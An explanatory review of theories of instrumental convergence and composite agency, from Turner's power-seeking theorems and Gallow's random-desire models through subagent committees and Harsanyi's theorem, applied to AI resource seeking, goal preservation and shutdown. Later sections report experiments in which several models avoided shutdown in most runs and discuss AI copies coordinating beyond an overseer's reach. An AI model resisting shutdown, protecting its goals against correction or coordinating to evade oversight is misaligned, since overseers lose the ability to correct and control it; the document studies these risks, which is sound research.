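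In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems that deal directly with pursuit, by examining the best policy for an agent whose reward function is drawn at random. Suppose a robot presses a left or a right button three times. If it presses left first, a door locks, its other presses do nothing, and it ends up in room 1. If it presses right first, its next two presses determine which of rooms 2 to 5 it ends up in. If each room's utility is drawn from the same distribution, each of the five rooms is equally likely to be the best, so there is an 80 per cent chance that pressing right first is best. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, in a wide range of simple worlds, most reward functions make it best for a patient agent to keep more final states within reach, which they treat as a form of power. An agent that is switched off can usually reach only one final state.

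Drawing one number per room assumes that the robot's utility function is over outcomes. If its utility can also depend on which buttons it presses, we should draw one number for each sequence of three presses. Four of the eight sequences start with right, so the probability of pressing right first falls to 50 per cent. The locked door doesn't change this, because the robot can still press buttons behind it.

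Gallow also draws the agent's desires at random, but lets them cover everything about the world, including the choice the agent makes. For any two options, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. With n options, the probability of choosing any particular one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 25 per cent for three options and 12.5 per cent for four. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek resources, technology, intelligence or survival, but finds three other biases.

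The agent tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance. If an act leads to one outcome for certain, its expected utility is the utility of that outcome, which varies from one random draw of desires to another. If an act could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability, its expected utility is the average of their utilities and varies only half as much. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best of several options, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow notes that this could count against becoming more intelligent, since an agent may not know what its cleverer self would do.

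The agent also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose a. If it cares only about the prizes, it never has a reason to change. If it also cares about whether its desires change, it has three outcomes to compare: keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires with probability two-thirds, so the bias is weaker but remains.

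Finally, the agent tends to make choices that lead to further choices. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, and it can either take today's prize or wait and choose from four others, it will wait 80 per cent of the time. But this doesn't amount to self-preservation. Suppose it can end the game safely or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. Far more plans begin with roulette than with safety, so an agent with random desires that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play.

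Even where a bias exists, it may be small. Gallow points out that someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to choose either. Critics respond that Gallow's models contain nothing like acquiring resources, so they could hardly show a tendency to do it.

The random draws are another weakness of both Turner's and Gallow's theorems. If the value of each possible world is drawn separately, an agent may love a world with a million digits of π and hate one with a million and one. Goals that people build or train into machines are rarely like that. An AI that wants digits, money or clicks usually wants more of them, so extra resources would help it. Gallow grants the random draws for the sake of argument, but suspects that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary.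 Gallow also thinks that only empirical work can show what future systems will want, if they want anything.

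## A committee of subagents in place of a single agent

The theorems about instrumental convergence assume that each agent has a single utility function. Some systems, such as a committee or a person who wants both to sleep and to finish a report, are easier to describe as several subagents, each with its own utility function, that have to settle on one action. Whether the conclusions about ideal maximisers also apply to these systems depends on how the subagents decide. The simplest rule to analyse gives each subagent a veto.

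### Two members with a veto each

Suppose two flatmates share a television and change the programme only if neither objects. An observer who can see only the screen treats the pair as one agent. Their utilities are:

| Programme | Football fan | Opera lover |
|---|---|---|
| News | 1 | 1 |
| Live match | 3 | 0 |
| Repeat of an old match | 2 | 0 |
| Opera | 0 | 3 |

If the old match is on, they will switch to the live one, because the fan gains and the opera lover loses nothing. But if the news is on, the opera lover vetoes either match, and if either match is on, the fan vetoes the news. The pair has no preference between the news and either match, so its preferences are incomplete. This differs from indifference, because someone indifferent between the news and the old match would switch from the news to anything slightly better than the old match, but this pair won't switch even to the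 live one.

No utility function represents these preferences. If the news had higher utility than a match, the pair would switch from the match to the news, and if it had lower utility, they would switch from the news to the match. They do neither, so the news must have the same utility as both the live match and the old one. The two matches would then have equal utility, but the pair prefers the live one.

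Nobody can use the pair as a money pump, though. Every switch they accept raises at least one member's utility and lowers neither, so the total always goes up and they can never return to where they started. If they both value money, any fee for switching counts as part of the outcome, so no series of switches can leave them with the same programme and less money. The total is not the pair's utility function, because they refuse to switch from the news to the live match even though that would raise the total from 2 to 3.

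In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) argued that a committee whose members have vetoes can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Each member has its own ranking of all the options, and one option is above another in every ranking exactly when the agent prefers it. For the news and the two matches, the rankings "live, old, news" and "news, live, old" are enough. But a committee that fits a system's preferences need not exist inside the system, just as a utility function that fits a robot's twitches need not describe anything the robot wants.

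Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Suppose shares rise and then fall back to their old price, and a bold investor sells to a cautious one at the peak. The bold investor now has more of the money, so the market will respond differently to the next risky offer, even though the price is the same as before. The traders will never agree to restore the old distribution of wealth, because the bold investor would lose money. A market can therefore lack a utility function and still be impossible to exploit. Wentworth also suggested, as a hypothesis to test, that people resemble committees, since their choices often depend on how they reached their present situation.

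### A coin toss that both members accept

In *Why Subagents?*, the committee's preferences stay incomplete. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares later persuaded Wentworth that such a committee has a reason to change. When the flatmates are watching the news, worth (1, 1), one vetoes a switch to the live match, worth (3, 0), and the other vetoes a switch to the opera, worth (0, 3). But a fair coin toss between the match and the opera is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 to each of them, so both prefer it to the news. They only have to promise beforehand that the loser won't veto the result.

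The pair now acts as if it were maximising the sum of the two utilities, which is 3 for the match, 3 for the opera and 2 for the news. With unequal weights, the pair wouldn't toss a coin. For example, if the fan's utility had a weight of 0.6 and the opera lover's 0.4, the match would be worth 1.8 and the opera 1.2, so the pair would always watch the match. More generally, if the members can use coins of any bias, any arrangement that can't be made better for one without making it worse for the other maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

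In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) extend the argument to a series of trades. Two friends, John and David, share a pizza. David's utilities are 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy, while John's are 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they can only get from mushroom to pepperoni by trading for anchovy first, John vetoes the first trade, and David would veto the second.

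Suppose that on 20 evenings in 100 the flatmates have mushroom and can trade it for anchovy, and on the other 80 they have anchovy and can trade it for pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes completely, David's average utility would fall from 2.6 to 2.2, because he would lose too much anchovy. But if John always gives up his veto and David gives up his on a random quarter of the anchovy evenings, they have anchovy as often as before and pepperoni in place of mushroom. Each then gains 0.2 on average. Wentworth and Lorell argue that members can use random agreements like this to improve on any preferences with a gap like the flatmates', and that once no such gaps remain, a utility function fits the group's preferences.

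They present this as a sketch and point out that it may fail if the members disagree about which offers are likely. The argument also assumes that the friends plan ahead when they sign the agreement but not when they trade. Thornley objects that if the friends knew an offer of pepperoni was coming, they could accept the anchovy as a step towards it without signing anything. If they never looked ahead, they wouldn't notice that they had missed a gain, so they would have no reason to change. A designer or a training process might still complete their preferences for them.

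Thornley's objection is weaker against the flatmates' coin toss, because looking ahead doesn't remove the need for a promise. But agreeing to one toss doesn't fill every gap in their preferences. Their vetoes guarantee that they avoid certain losses, without guaranteeing that they take every certain gain. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the Wentworth character argues that real systems take every certain gain much less often than they avoid certain losses. He is probably right about most human groups, because contracts cost money to draw up and enforce. Subagents inside one computer program might find it easier to make binding agreements.

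### Harsanyi's theorem and its assumptions

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

The conditions are:

- Each member's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
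- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. (If the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one member does and no member prefers the other, one can choose weights that are all positive.)
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.

The flatmates with vetoes don't meet the second condition, because their joint preferences are incomplete. So the theorem shows what kind of maximiser a committee would be if it became one, but not that it must become one. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Doubling all of the fan's utilities leaves the fan's preferences unchanged, but doubles the fan's influence unless someone halves the fan's weight.

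The fourth condition often fails in practice. Suppose one member thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and another thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. They could agree that the first will decide everything if it rains and the second if it doesn't. Each then expects a 90 per cent chance of being in charge, which is more than any fixed pair of weights could give them both. The group's weights would depend on whose forecast turned out to be right.

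The flatmates can fail the second condition if they care about fairness. If they prefer tossing a coin to always watching the match and to always watching the opera, they violate the independence axiom, since a maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, takes such cases as evidence that expected utility is the wrong theory for groups. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and each extra cake is worth as much to them as the last. Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities then means giving all the cake to one of them, unless the weights make every division equally good. Critics reply that this follows from the odd assumption that a tenth cake is as good as a first. If each person's utility were the square root of the number of cakes they got, the sum for ten cakes would be 4.47 with an equal split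 and only 3.16 if one person got them all. Ngo's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that members have a reason to lie about their utilities, and whoever loses a coin toss has a reason to break the agreement.

### Agents made of agents

Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, calls for a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, such as companies made of departments and states made of citizens. The theory should treat wholes and parts as the same kind of object. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract would not qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should also describe conflicts between levels, as when a company gains agency by reducing that of its employees, and eventually define exactly what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. Kulveit compares the present situation to the period before game theory, when generals and gamblers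 knew a lot about conflict but had no common mathematics for it.

A reviewer of Kulveit's proposal offered a small model in which the members of a group can count as agents even when the group doesn't. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. An observer may attribute intent to a choice if it is the only best choice for some combination of beliefs and utilities. If both players toss coins, the observer can interpret each as believing that the other would foresee and beat a fixed choice, which would make tossing the only best choice. But the observer can't attribute intent to the pair, because two coin tosses produce an average of the four possible results, and an average can't be the only best option. If both players chose heads, the pair would also count as an agent.

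Ngo's own proposal, from 2025, is called coalitional agency. He argues that expected utility theory wrongly separates beliefs from goals, although both depend on the same concepts and change when those concepts change. It also has little to say about habits that an agent learns by trial and error before it knows why they work. He thinks active inference handles beliefs and goals better but doesn't explain how goals within one agent compete and bargain. He would give the subagents three ways of settling their differences:

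- Prediction markets for beliefs: a subagent that thinks an event is likelier than its price suggests can buy a claim on it, and profits if it is right.
- Auctions for actions: subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward, so exaggerating a plan's value costs the bidder money.
- Votes for values: the winner is one subagent's favourite, drawn at random in proportion to its share of the vote.

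Random voting encourages compromise. If the football fan has 60 per cent of the vote and the opera lover 40 per cent, their expected payoffs are 1.8 and 1.2. A film worth 2 to each would be better for both, so they have a reason to agree to vote for it. But the method also rewards anyone who starts with an extreme demand to win concessions. Ngo hopes that groups of utility maximisers would arrive at something like this system by bargaining, but he describes the work as tentative and has not proved that they would.

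Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) formalized part of this idea in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and treat each outcome's utility as the logarithm of its probability. To combine two agents with equal weights, one can multiply their probabilities for each outcome, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

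Suppose one agent gives soup, salad and pasta the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. The combined agent gives soup 0.94 and the others 0.03 each. Each member's expected utility rises from −0.36 to −0.32, because the group chooses their shared favourite more often than either would alone. Averaging the probabilities instead would lower both members' expected utility to −0.45.

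Lee and colleagues prove that a group cannot benefit all its members if it averages their probabilities or if there are only two outcomes. For example, if one coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, any compromise makes heads less likely than it is for the first coin. They also prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. But because every probability distribution counts as an agent in their theory, including a loaded coin's, the theory can show only which collections benefit their members, not which are agents.

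Some critics think that any theory that applies equally to cells, people and countries will miss what matters most. One of them accepts that natural selection might explain some patterns at every scale. Ants in a colony cooperate because selection acts on the colony as a whole, and companies can plan ten years ahead if no rival could bankrupt them sooner. But selection doesn't explain how millions of people who will never meet can build a country and start a space programme. Explaining that requires knowing how human minds extend their values to strangers. The objection shows that a general theory would be incomplete, as game theory is, but not that it would be useless. Still, nobody has yet used such a theory to predict something that a specialist in companies or ants didn't already know.

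### Whether researchers are confused about agency

"We are confused about agency" is a common saying in agent foundations, a mathematical branch of AI safety research that developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People use it to argue that developers should delay advanced AI until the mathematics is better. The post *We are confused about agency* gives a roughly 65 per cent chance that the saying is wrong. It compares agency to life, which has many forms and mechanisms even though all living things are subject to evolution and thermodynamics. On this view, economics, statistics and learning theory already supply most of the concepts, and researchers should work on narrower puzzles, such as how one system can reliably allow another to correct it.

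One reader compares expected utility theory to physics before Einstein, when physicists could make good predictions about space and time but had found anomalies that pointed to a better theory. The post's defence is that physics may be unusual, and that there may be no equally elegant theory of agents with limited time and memory. Another reader points out that a biologist in 1900 knew about evolution but not about how genes regulate each other, and so lacked fundamental concepts. A third wants to understand agents the way nuclear engineers understand power plants, well enough to predict their output and likely faults.

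Somebody also asked which of about 20 candidates were agents. According to the answers, an ant swarm, a dog and Amazon were agents, a thermostat was a very weak agent or none at all, and evolution was not an agent. People can disagree about such cases without being confused, just as geographers can know a landform's height and still disagree about whether it is a hill or a mountain. But researchers can't yet say when a committee will start to behave like a single maximiser, and several arguments about AI risk depend on the answer.

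### Seeking resources

A committee usually has the same reason to acquire resources as a single maximiser, because no member would veto more computers if they helped every member. The argument weakens when one member cares about the people who would lose out. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that an AI system would care so little about its other goals that it would disempower humanity for the sake of power.

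The protection that the other goals provide depends on the decision rule. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to one member and −3 to another who cares about human welfare. A committee with vetoes rejects the plan, but one that adds the utilities with equal weights accepts it. If members tend to bargain away their vetoes, as Wentworth and Lorell argue, the protection may not last. Thorstad also cites GPT-4o's answer that it would not give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, but a good answer is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the power.

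Noise can make little difference on average. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider a Pac-Man player who can be caught by a ghost or survive to reach an apple or a cherry. If the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, a player who always chooses the best ending survives under four of the six ways of assigning those utilities. A noisy player, who chooses better endings more often than worse ones but not always, also survives two-thirds of the time, averaged over the six assignments, as does a player who picks an ending completely at random.

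The last case shows how little the tendency reveals about motives, since the random player survives only because two of the three endings allow it. Thorstad raises a related problem for the earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues. If the designers replaced the ghost with a door to ten harmless rooms that nobody could leave, most ways of assigning utilities would favour going through the door. A sensible agent might treat the ten rooms as one, in which case counting endings is a poor guide to its behaviour.

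### Resisting changes to goals

A single maximiser has a reason to keep its goals, because a future self with other goals would do less to achieve the present ones. The argument still holds, and may be stronger, for a committee whose members have vetoes. If someone offered to turn the opera lover into a second football fan, the first fan would be delighted, but the opera lover could block the change. If the members vote instead, an outsider can change the committee's goals by winning over enough of them. A committee may also want to change itself, as the flatmates do when they give up their vetoes, but it resists changes in the balance between its members.

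A composite system could also resist change without any member trying to. Some language model users have reported a "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to play a helpful character makes it easier to bring out a hostile one. Lee and colleagues prove that if trainers give a good character more weight while keeping the model's overall behaviour almost the same, opposing influences must grow to offset it. But trainers usually want the overall behaviour to change. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the characters in their mathematics may not correspond to identifiable parts of a real model.

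If noise affects only a system's actions, the system still has a reason to protect its goals but will do so less reliably. If its goals vary from one occasion to the next, it has no lasting goal to protect, although while pursuing one of them it might act to make that goal permanent.

### Resisting shutdown

A committee might be easier to switch off than a maximiser, since a single member that respected the off switch could veto every plan to disable it. But if the system had to save its work and stop itself, any member that wanted to continue could veto the shutdown. The veto helps only if the system shuts down by default when it takes no action, and somebody still has to build a member that reliably respects the switch.

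In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proposes using incomplete preferences directly, by training an agent to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way to collect coins on small grids. The agents learned to choose a run length at random and then collect as many coins as they could in that time. The training target includes the entropy of the run length, which is highest when all lengths are equally likely, so unpredictability is part of the safety design.

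Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. If an agent can collect one coin in a short run and 100 in a long one, choosing between them at random with equal odds yields an average of 50.5 coins instead of 100. He also thinks the danger may be smaller than Thornley assumes, because a request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong. An agent that would otherwise prefer to continue might prefer to stop once somebody asks, just as Thorstad's dog drops something he would rather eat. This requires an agent that cares about what people want, so it gives a reason to doubt that agents will inevitably resist shutdown, but doesn't guarantee that they will obey.

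Thorstad reviews experiments with mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 models that asking for another maths problem would lead to their being shut down. Three 2025 models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Adding instructions to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated resistance to shutdown in the three models they tested.

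Noise weakens a system's resistance if people can try again. A system that has a 90 per cent chance of resisting each attempt, independently of the others, has only a 35 per cent chance of resisting all ten of ten attempts. But if the system needs to succeed only once, for example by copying itself elsewhere, its occasional failures to resist won't protect anyone.

### Acting as one across many copies

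Some people fear that many copies of an AI system would act together because they share the same goals. This is most plausible if all the copies aim for the same outcome in the world, and least plausible if they have opposing tasks, such as bargaining for a buyer and for a seller. If each copy is a committee of subagents, different instructions could also put different subagents in charge of different copies. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting a member of a group into identical parts, without changing its total weight, doesn't affect the group's combined behaviour. But those parts contribute to a single decision, so the result doesn't show how separate copies would behave when each makes its own.

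Noise weakens the argument when copies can't communicate. Suppose ten copies must all choose the same one of two equally good plans. If each tosses its own coin, they all agree only about once in 512 attempts. They can solve this by exchanging messages or using the same random number, but then the argument depends on how they coordinate. An overseer could stop the coin-tossing copies from agreeing by blocking their messages, but this wouldn't work on deterministic copies with identical instructions, because they would choose the same plan without communicating.
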